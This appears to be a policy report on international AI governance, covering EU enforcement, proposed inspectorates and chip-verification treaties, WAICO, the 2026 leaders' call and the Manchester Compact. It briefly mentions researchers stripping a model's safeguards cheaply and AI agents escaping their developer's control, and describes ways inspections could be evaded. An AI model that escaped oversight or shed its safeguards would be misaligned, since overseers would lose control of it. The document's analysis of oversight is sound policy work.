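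Few companies would give up the European market, since a fine is at most 3% of turnover and Europe is usually worth much more than that. Delaying a product for a few months costs them less, and it leaves Europeans with older models. Withdrawing a model would also only partly protect Europeans, because criminals elsewhere could still use it against them.

The Commission would hurt the EU's economy if it recalled a leading model, because European companies and public services rely on American AI. Developers know this, so the threat of a recall is most believable for a single dangerous version that the company can quickly replace.

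The United States could also retaliate. McNeil reports that President Trump was already irritated by large EU antitrust fines on American technology companies. In December 2025 the US government barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms. Washington also controls the export of the chips that the gigafactories need. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that in October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, acknowledged American opposition to international AI rules but said the EU would keep enforcing its own. Proceedings against two leading American AI companies would be the first real test of that promise.

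### Whether other states could copy it

The Office depends on three things that the EU took decades to build: laws that bind companies directly in every member country, a court whose rulings national courts follow, and a single market that few companies would give up. Other regional groups lack at least one of them. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations, for example, has a free trade area but no common court that could uphold a fine against a company.

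A large country such as India or Brazil could pass a similar law alone. If many did, developers would face a different audit in each country, and the tests by Singapore and South Korea suggest that the results would often conflict. A group of states could avoid this by passing matching laws that closed their markets to any model a joint auditor had not examined. Each state could then impose fines through its own courts. This would be slower and less uniform than the European system, but it would not require a new supranational court.

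Smaller countries already benefit to some extent. If the Commission makes a developer fix a model that it sells worldwide, users in Kenya will probably get the safer version too. But Kenya has no vote on what the Office examines, and confidentiality rules limit what the Office may tell Kenya's government about the results.

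## Proposals for an international AI inspectorate

The European AI Office can demand access to a model because the developer wants to sell it in Europe. An international inspectorate would also have to deal with countries and companies that no single market can pressure in this way. Leaders called for an oversight body in 2026, but no international inspectorate exists. The most detailed designs differ mainly in what the inspectors would examine: a country's AI regulator, its data centres, or individual models during training.

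### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would still supervise developers, and the organisation would judge whether each country's rules and enforcement met a common minimum. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Military AI would be exempt because agreement on it would take much longer.

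Suppose Malaysia, which has a large data centre industry, wants a certificate. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, it would have to introduce three kinds of licence:

- **For models.** A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It would have to describe the data, hardware and training procedure to the regulator in advance.
- **For companies.** Large developers would need a licence that depended on their security and their record of following the rules.
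- **For data centres.** Operators with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models.

The figures for models and data centres fit together, since 1,000 H100s would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about a month.

The organisation would read Malaysia's laws and assess whether the regulator could enforce them. If Malaysia had too few engineers, it could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, but Malaysian authorities would impose any penalties. If the organisation certified Malaysia, Malaysian companies could sell AI products to other members. They would also meet one of the conditions for buying advanced chips, although exporting countries could set others.

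Suppose a Malaysian operator rents thousands of chips to an unlicensed developer and the regulator does nothing. The organisation could first offer help, as foreign experts helped Kyrgyzstan to fix a safety problem after an aviation audit in 2016. If that failed, it would withdraw the certificate. Other members would stop buying Malaysian AI products and selling chips to Malaysia until the country corrected the fault.

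In the stronger version of the plan, members must write these trade restrictions into their own laws before they can be certified. Governments usually hope that others will bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but here the punishment would be automatic. A government that wanted to spare a rule-breaker would have to change its own law and risk losing its certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that this makes the agreement harder to launch, and that it could collapse if a few large markets left.

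The import ban would be difficult to apply. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a brake pad. Timber certifiers trace wood through every stage of production, but companies use AI in so many ways that tracing them all would be impractical. Members could more easily ban the sale of access to models from uncertified countries.

The plan also assumes that the leading AI countries regulate their own developers. The United States, where testing is voluntary, would probably fail the assessment. Members would then be more likely to lower the standard than to impose the required ban on AI that much of their economy uses.

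Trager and colleagues leave open how the organisation would make decisions. One model is the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, which reserves seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Under a similar rule, the United States and China would have guaranteed seats, and other countries could earn seats by catching up. Trager and colleagues would also give seats to countries without frontier developers, and to technical experts and civil society.

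### Lessons from aviation and banking

The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines and airports. It can't ground an aircraft, but governments act on its standards. The US aviation regulator independently assesses whether other countries meet those standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023.

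Trager and colleagues point out that there were 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded the organisation, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for much of the improvement.

The Financial Action Task Force does similar work on money laundering. The G7 set it up in 1989 without a treaty. Assessors from other countries check whether a government has adopted its 40 recommendations and whether the resulting laws work in practice. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list", and the worst go on a "black list". Banks and investors then become more cautious. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

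That is a heavy penalty for a body that cannot fine anyone, and governments respond to it. The share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. It is much harder to tell whether criminals launder less money as a result.

The task force has never put the United States or China on either list. North Korea and Iran have stayed on the black list for years because they had already lost most of their access to the world's banks. Such pressure works best on mid-sized economies that depend on trade. AI also differs from aviation because a government might gain from letting its AI developers take risks that fall partly on other countries, whereas no government gains when its airlines crash.

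### An atomic agency for AI and a treaty on chips

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and their data centres more directly. Like the IAEA, it would aim to spread the benefits of the technology and make sure people develop it safely. It would set standards, monitor compliance and help members gain access to AI.

The agency would grow out of existing cooperation. AI safety institutes would agree on how to test models, and governments would turn their methods into common standards at international summits. The agency would start by checking whether companies had published what they promised. It would then monitor large data centres remotely, and eventually send inspectors to make sure nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA did not have its standard agreement on inspections until the early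 1970s, more than a decade after it was founded.

A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to accept inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids members to export nuclear material and equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA's safeguards apply. Under Belfield's agreement, members would likewise sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.

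Members would begin with a register of these chips. Reports from only six companies could be enough to start it: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have an identity number, and sellers would report every transfer. If a chip went missing, the last registered holder would be responsible. Later chips would include security features, such as a way to confirm their location.

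Stockpiling chips would help a country only until they went out of date. The supply of AI chips is also easier to control than the supply of nuclear equipment, because a single company dominates many of the steps in making them, while each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

In 2024 Belfield cited assessments that few chips were being smuggled past the existing American controls. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, which suggests a much bigger problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. A register would make such smuggling easier to trace, but only if inspectors regularly checked it against the chips in the racks.

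Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that governments don't agree on the danger, that AI is software rather than a physical material, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that tests of new models will provide evidence about the danger, and that training a frontier model takes enormous, visible data centres even though the result is software. The point about data centres works for training, but it doesn't help once somebody has copied the finished model, which is only a large file.

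Like Belfield's partnership, the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China, so it would inspect friendly countries but not the second-largest AI power. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might also resent rules written by the chip producers, much as many states resent the NPT for allowing only some countries to have nuclear weapons.

### What the atomic agency found and could not compel

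Belfield disputes the claim that the IAEA has failed. The agency's record is mixed. For decades after 1957, its inspectors mainly checked the sites that governments declared, and they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then began to use intelligence from governments. In 1997 it introduced a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places, including some undeclared ones.

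**North Korea** admitted inspectors in 1992 and said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The agency reported the refusal to the UN Security Council that April, but neither body could force North Korea to open the sites. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium programme in 1994. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009.

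Iran hid an enrichment plant at Natanz until an opposition group revealed it in August 2002. Inspectors visited in February 2003 and later found traces of highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. A 2015 agreement with six powers limited the programme and gave inspectors much more access. They repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and ended the additional inspections in February 2021.

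On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and in November it ended a September deal to resume inspections. As of late November 2025, inspectors had returned to several undamaged sites but not to the three bombed sites, and they could not establish what had happened to about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The situation may have changed since.

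The agency was good at catching false statements once it had access, but it sometimes needed a tip from outside to know where to look. Detection would be harder for an AI inspectorate, because training a model leaves nothing like the uranium dust that inspectors collect on cotton swabs. The inspectorate would also have less time. Three and a half years passed between the discovery of Natanz and the report to the Security Council. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow about 280-fold over the same length of time.

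The nuclear comparison also fails on the question of who has to accept inspection. The NPT requires full inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the most powerful countries, because the frontier developers are based there.

### A treaty with a compute threshold

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty covering all models above a compute threshold, ideally including military ones. AI safety institutes would test each model at intervals during training, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private auditors would examine the developer's security and risk management, and whether its staff take safety seriously. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computing they used.

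If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. The network would depend on the developer's own government to act, whereas the European Commission can fine a company directly. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would work only if both the United States and China joined. They see trade and a share of AI's benefits as the most promising ways to attract members.

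They let the institutes set the threshold. Other proposals include treaties drafted by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, and by the campaign group PauseAI. The table shows how many H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, would reach each threshold in 29 days.

| Proposal or law | Threshold in FLOP | H100s needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 |
| Bilge | 10<sup>23</sup> | 100 |
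| Trager and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,000 |
| PauseAI and the EU's AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10,000 |
| MacAskill's allied project | 10<sup>27</sup> | 1,000,000 |

The lowest threshold would bring a university laboratory with one good chip under an international treaty. The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. Bilge would reserve models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban any above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about a twentieth of the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory.

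It is also unclear what a test would have to show before the institutes could stop a training run. Scholefield and colleagues discuss Luca Righetti's argument that a model which can't answer difficult biology questions is probably no help in making a biological weapon, but that answering them doesn't prove a model is dangerous. Righetti wants tests whose results would clearly justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps people without expertise.

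Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to prove that a model is safe, as builders of nuclear power stations must, though they accept that nobody can fully do this yet. The British institute has said its tests can't certify a system as safe. Until the tests improve, audits of security and management are the more dependable part of the plan, because inspectors in other industries already know how to do them.

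The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, wants the United States and China to lead a halt. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, move AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that could make training more efficient. The US government would have to reverse its present policy to sign it.

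### How inspectors would check compliance

All these plans would start with declarations, in which a developer states which chips it has, what it is training and how it has tested the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They must confirm that the declared work is what the developer says it is, and make sure that nobody is using known or hidden data centres for undeclared work. The paper describes six layers of checks for operations that use thousands of chips for months.

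| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | Needs years of development |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips, to compare with the declaration | Needs development, but could be added to some existing data centres |
| Sensors | Meters measure signs of activity such as power use, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Needs development, but could be added to existing data centres |
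| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Available now, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Available now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for hidden data centres and secret projects | Available now, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

Each layer could in principle be enough to verify an agreement, but together they would make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, a hidden data centre might go unmetered, but hundreds of people would have to keep it secret.

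*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the technical readiness of 20 methods. Inspectors could already use cloud companies' billing records, customs data, electricity meters and visits to data centres. A meter can show that a large computer is busy, but it can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that combines several kinds of data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise the training.

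Inspectors can check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If someone had tampered with 1% of the chips in a large data centre, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of including at least one of them, whether the building held 50,000 chips or 500,000. This works only if the inspectors choose the chips themselves and can recognise tampering.

A chip register and a basic location check need more engineering but no scientific breakthrough. In a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds can be no more than 300 km away. Delaying the reply could make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of these servers would cost less than $1 million over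 several years.

Reliable records of what the chips are doing will take longer to develop. In one scheme, chips regularly save a snapshot of the model during training, along with a short code calculated from it. Any later change to the snapshot would produce a different code. An inspector can pick two consecutive snapshots and have a trusted computer repeat the training between them. If the result matches the second snapshot, the developer's account of that period is probably true. Researchers have not yet shown that this method is secure against cheating or efficient enough for the largest training runs.

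Confidential computing could let inspectors test a model without seeing it. Part of the chip is sealed so that even the computer's owner can't look inside. After both sides review the program, the developer puts in the model, the inspectors add their secret questions, and only the score comes out. The chips in many data centres can already do this for small jobs. Ansari considers the technology unready for a whole frontier training run, and the United Nations brief warns that it may not withstand attacks by the most capable governments.

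Ansari expects the most important missing tools, such as chips that count their own operations securely, to take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If serious work began in 2026, they would be common between about 2032 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, so the present producers might no longer be able to insist on these features. Among experts consulted for the United Nations brief, the most optimistic thought large-scale production could be reached in two years with tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

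An inspectorate founded soon would therefore rely on declarations, sales records, visits and staff. These could expose violations by a careless company or a broadly cooperative government, but a determined major power would have a fair chance of hiding one. Ansari argues that chips don't need to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering costs companies more than compliance and leaves traces when a government does it.

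### Rivals have tested each other's methods before

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty did not take effect for 16 years, partly because the American government did not trust the methods for checking compliance. The Soviets preferred to estimate an explosion's size from distant seismic waves. The Americans wanted to bury a cable close to the bomb and calculate the explosion's size from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable.

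They tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each side learned what the other's equipment could detect before having to accept its permanent use. The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

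The United States and China could run a similar trial with AI. Each could train a small model of no strategic value while the other's engineers tried to confirm the declared number of operations. The trial would be easiest to run in one of the jointly guarded, neutral data centres that the United Nations brief suggests. Even if it succeeded, inspectors of AI would also want to know what the finished model can do, whereas the 1988 experiment had to establish only the size of an explosion.

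### Is compute still a good measure of danger?

A threshold based on compute becomes less useful as developers find more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, as in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today will be above a fixed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but a model with the same performance will take only 10<sup>24</sup> in four years and fall below it. A model can also become more capable after training if it has more time to reason, or more dangerous with very little extra training. Gomes cites experiments in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards for less than $0.20.

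*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes using tests to keep the threshold up to date. Whenever a new model matched an older one's results with less compute, regulators could lower the threshold, leaving a wide margin for error. The rule would stay aimed at the same level of ability, but it would cover more developers every year. European regulators face pressure to raise their threshold instead, and Ansari cites a recommendation to set it at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

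Scholefield and colleagues reply that the threshold is only a first filter for choosing which models the institutes test, and that the institutes can add other criteria. Compute also remains a good guide to who will reach a new level of ability first, since the leading companies have efficient methods as well as the most chips. An inspectorate that watched the largest training runs could warn governments about a dangerous ability some years before it became cheap to build. It could not keep that ability rare afterwards, especially if developers learn to train large models on scattered computers. Companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, though these are far smaller than frontier models.

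### Would inspections give away secrets?

A close inspection of an AI model could teach a rival how to build it. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

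Certifying countries offers some protection, because only the national regulator sees inside a company. Trager and colleagues call this a firewall. International staff would examine the regulator's work, so a Chinese official would have no reason to enter an American laboratory. But the organisation would depend on regulators who may want their own country's companies to win. Baker and colleagues look for ways to check a company directly while revealing as little as possible, and Belfield would limit visits to a few randomly chosen racks of chips.

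The organisation's experts would also need some secret information to write good standards. For example, they could not set a sensible compute threshold without knowing how efficient the best training methods had become. The IAEA faced a similar problem when governments began to give it intelligence. It limited access to a few staff, made them sign confidentiality agreements and let governments brief the director general in private. A country could also recommend an AI standard without explaining the discovery behind it, though others would then have less reason to accept it. Trager and colleagues expect countries with frontier developers to still withhold some information, even where sharing it would benefit the public.

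Allies may accept these risks more readily. The United States and China would each have to assume that the other would use inspections to spy, so they would probably begin with checks such as chip counts, which expose no training methods. Even a chip count would reveal to each government how much computing power its rival has.

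## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the leaders' call for an oversight body

The inspectorates described above exist only in papers and draft treaties. Governments agreed to much weaker measures in 2026. On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is meant to help its members develop and use AI. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, but not from China or the United States, called for tighter control of frontier models and suggested that the United Nations consider a new oversight institution.

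### The Shanghai founders

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in July 2025. Before the signing a year later, no country had formally announced it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

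*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, lists the first 37 members. None belongs to the EU or the G7, and India is not among them. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's land and people. But national population figures add up to about 40% of the world's people, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that total.

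Their share of computing power is much smaller. Any hardware they shared would come mostly from China, which has received only about a tenth of recent AI compute and is itself short of advanced chips.

### Votes, money and the three-country rule

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analysed the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO will have a Council of all its members, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. A Council meeting is valid only if two-thirds of all members attend. The Council must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. The table shows the resulting numbers, assuming that everyone who attends votes.

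| Members | Needed for a valid meeting | Votes to pass a decision at the smallest valid meeting | Votes to pass a decision if all attend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Eighteen of the 38 members could make a decision for everyone. China has no veto under these rules, and if all 38 members attended, 13 could block a proposal China supported.

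China will probably have more influence at the beginning, because the agreement takes effect after only three countries have ratified it. Magliveras worries that two or three states could end up running an organisation designed for dozens. Those first members could elect the chairperson, adopt the financial rules and set the scale of contributions. Countries that ratified later would need consensus or a two-thirds majority to change those decisions.

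China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the founding members, by then 38, to ratify. The agreement still needed two more ratifications at that point.

Members will pay annual contributions based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. That system has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider how developed a country is and what it can afford. The agreement doesn't specify amounts.

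WAICO can also accept money or other help from outside governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve each contribution, and no contribution may distort the organisation's aims. That safeguard could be hard to apply. If a Chinese cloud company offered free computing for a training course in Zambia, the students would learn to use its software, and the company would probably gain customers even if it attached no conditions to the gift.

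### What the members promise

WAICO covers only civilian AI. Its functions under the agreement include:

- matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it;
- helping countries train people and build up their skills;
- coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards;
- encouraging members to develop open-source AI together.

None of these functions obliges a member to give the others computing time, data or a model. In LUMI, by contrast, a country that pays 3% of the cost can claim 3% of the machine's computing time. A Zambian ministry that joined WAICO could use the matching service to find a Chinese supplier of software for reading X-rays, but it would presumably have to negotiate the price and patient data protections itself.

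Open-weight models are the easiest thing for China to share, since another copy costs almost nothing. But several Chinese companies already let anyone download theirs, so a country doesn't have to join WAICO to get them. Poorer members probably have more to gain from training and from help adapting models to their own languages.

The work on standards may have the largest long-term effect. If members' engineers train on Chinese systems and their ministries buy them, Chinese technical standards could spread without a Council vote. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and leaves open whether members will have a real say in the standards.

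Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. He describes no provision that would let it inspect a data centre, test a model or punish a member. The clearest obligation he describes is the annual contribution, which a member must pay in full even if it leaves. Leaving requires at least a year's notice.

Dennis and colleagues proposed giving states access to AI if they accept safety rules. WAICO offers access but requires no checks in return, which helps explain how China could gather so many members in a year. It also means that a member would not lose access for letting its companies take dangerous risks.

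The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and said the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). For many of the founders, a say in AI governance is probably a large part of the attraction. They have no vote in the European AI Office, and of them only Kenya belongs to the network of testing institutes.

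### The call from Norway and Finland

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started the September call, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They published it on 21 September, and the Dutch government released it the next day. The official text in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 names: two from Finland, one from each of 19 other countries, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission.

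Besides Norway and Finland, the countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries on 22 September and named the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as absent. The list stayed open, and France joined soon afterwards.

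None of the original 20 countries is home to a leading frontier AI developer. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa also belong to WAICO. They joined both without difficulty because neither text requires anything that conflicts with the other.

In their first request, the leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. The call itself created no legal duties, and the leaders did not promise to pass a law requiring tests. Eight of the 20 countries are in the EU, where the AI Act already requires developers to test the most capable models.

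The leaders' request also doesn't define how much access is enough. An evaluator who can only type questions into the finished product may never find out what the model can do once someone removes its safeguards. The EU's code of practice requires companies to give some outside evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. A company could say it had met the leaders' request with either kind of access.

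The leaders' second request is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that every region has access to expertise and evaluations it can trust. Five of the ten members of the testing institutes' network were among the first signatories, so some of the necessary staff and methods already exist. But the leaders set no date and did not say what counts as a serious incident or where a government should send its report. After an incident such as the hacking of Hugging Face in July, other governments would still depend on what the company chose to disclose and what its home government chose to pass on.

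Finally, the leaders asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Agreeing to explore the idea would not commit anyone to creating the institution. Even if one were created, its power to convene states would be much weaker than the power to stop a training run, which several of the earlier inspectorate designs include.

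A capability threshold tracks danger more closely than a compute threshold, but it is harder to apply. A developer can calculate the compute for a training run before it starts. Nobody can be sure whether a model can break into a bank's network until somebody tests it, and testers may disagree, as Singapore and South Korea did over the same scenarios. If a threshold fell between two such results, states might spend their emergency meeting arguing about whether the model had crossed it.

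### What the UN's two bodies can do

The existing mechanisms include two bodies that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who review published research and write a yearly report. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments, companies and researchers discuss that report and ways of working together. The Dialogue first met in July 2026.

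The panel resembles the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues outlined. It could be most useful to governments with no testing institute, which now rely on what developers or larger countries tell them. The panel is not allowed to tell governments which policies to adopt, and its mandate excludes military AI. It also has no right to see a company's models or unpublished test results, so it may not learn of a new danger before the public does. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

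The Dialogue lets small countries question the large ones in public, but it cannot adopt binding rules. Magliveras goes further and says the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation of AI. This forecast is probably too strong. The UN's climate panel can't make rules either, yet governments adopted a climate treaty in 1992, two years after its first report. However, that treaty set no binding limits on emissions and came about only because governments chose to negotiate it.

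A majority in the General Assembly could create the institution the leaders want, but it could not make the United States or China open a data centre to inspectors. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September, two days after the leaders published their call.

### The Paris declaration

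A smaller group made firmer promises in Paris on 9 November. The signatories were six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers.

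The signatories committed to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They also agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, except for sensitive ones, and to create a public repository that might hold test methods and results. This would go further than the anonymous scores of the joint exercises. But someone has to decide which findings are sensitive, and a company with a poor result will want a broad definition.

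The declaration also promises "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with independent outside evaluation. National authorities set or recognise those standards. For a model sold in France, that could mean the AI Act, which the company must obey anyway. Where a government has set no standards, the company has nothing to comply with. The declaration is still the only one of these texts in which American developers and foreign governments made the same commitments. A company that broke its word would at least embarrass itself in front of governments that are also potential customers.

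### The Manchester Compact

Britain did not sign the September call. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, Stanciuc reported. The G20 brings together 19 large economies, the EU and the African Union. On 12 November, Britain and Norway, one of the call's founders, issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers compute, defence, AI security and international governance.

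On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham would propose a "Manchester Compact" to the G20. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Its subjects overlap heavily with those of the September call, but the G20 is a more promising place to raise them because the United States, China, India and Japan are all members. Of the G20's 19 countries, five signed the call at its launch and five were among WAICO's first 37 members, with South Africa in both groups. The other ten were in neither group.

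The G20 works by consensus and has no court or inspectors, so any member could block a compact, and an adopted one would be only a political promise. Its ministers had already issued a statement on AI in September 2026 that stressed national sovereignty. The United States and China can both support that principle, which also features in China's plans for WAICO. But sovereignty is hard to reconcile with independent checks. A government could endorse such checks in Manchester and then insist that its own agency was independent enough to do them at home.

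Chatham House argued in December 2026 that the compact needs both the United States and China. That seems right, because almost all frontier developers are in those countries, and each government will fear that rules binding only its own companies would help the other. The two governments have agreed on short texts about AI before, but without any way to check compliance. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and a year later their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

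Burnham may therefore have to choose between a compact with real checks, which one or both might refuse, and a statement of principle that everyone can sign. Another option could be an agreement to report incidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Neither had to let in inspectors or reveal how its weapons worked. A similar promise about AI agents that escape their developer's control would give governments some warning, though a government could pass on only what its companies had told it.

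Britain could strengthen its case by legislating first. But the magazine Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham has indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. Until Britain passes such a law, it will be asking other countries for independent checks that it doesn't require of developers in London.

### A standards body run by the companies

Leading AI companies have a rival plan to create their own standards body. There are good practical arguments for this. Their engineers know the newest models best and could revise an outdated test in weeks, whereas the governments in the testing network took more than a year after their first exercise to publish agreed principles. Competitors in different countries could also adopt the same standard without waiting for a treaty.

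The companies already have a modest version of such a body in the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to develop safety practices. Its members have since agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the forum cannot make a member delay a release. A new body would have the same weakness unless the companies gave it power over themselves. They would also have to trust it not to favour whichever company paid the most or already had the strictest methods.

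The American nuclear industry shows that self-regulation can work. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear power stations founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams inspect and rate each station about every two years. The ratings stay confidential, but chief executives learn how their rivals did, and stations with good ratings pay less for insurance. In 1988 the institute's president wrote to the board of a Philadelphia company that had ignored years of criticism of its Peach Bottom station, and the company's leaders soon left.

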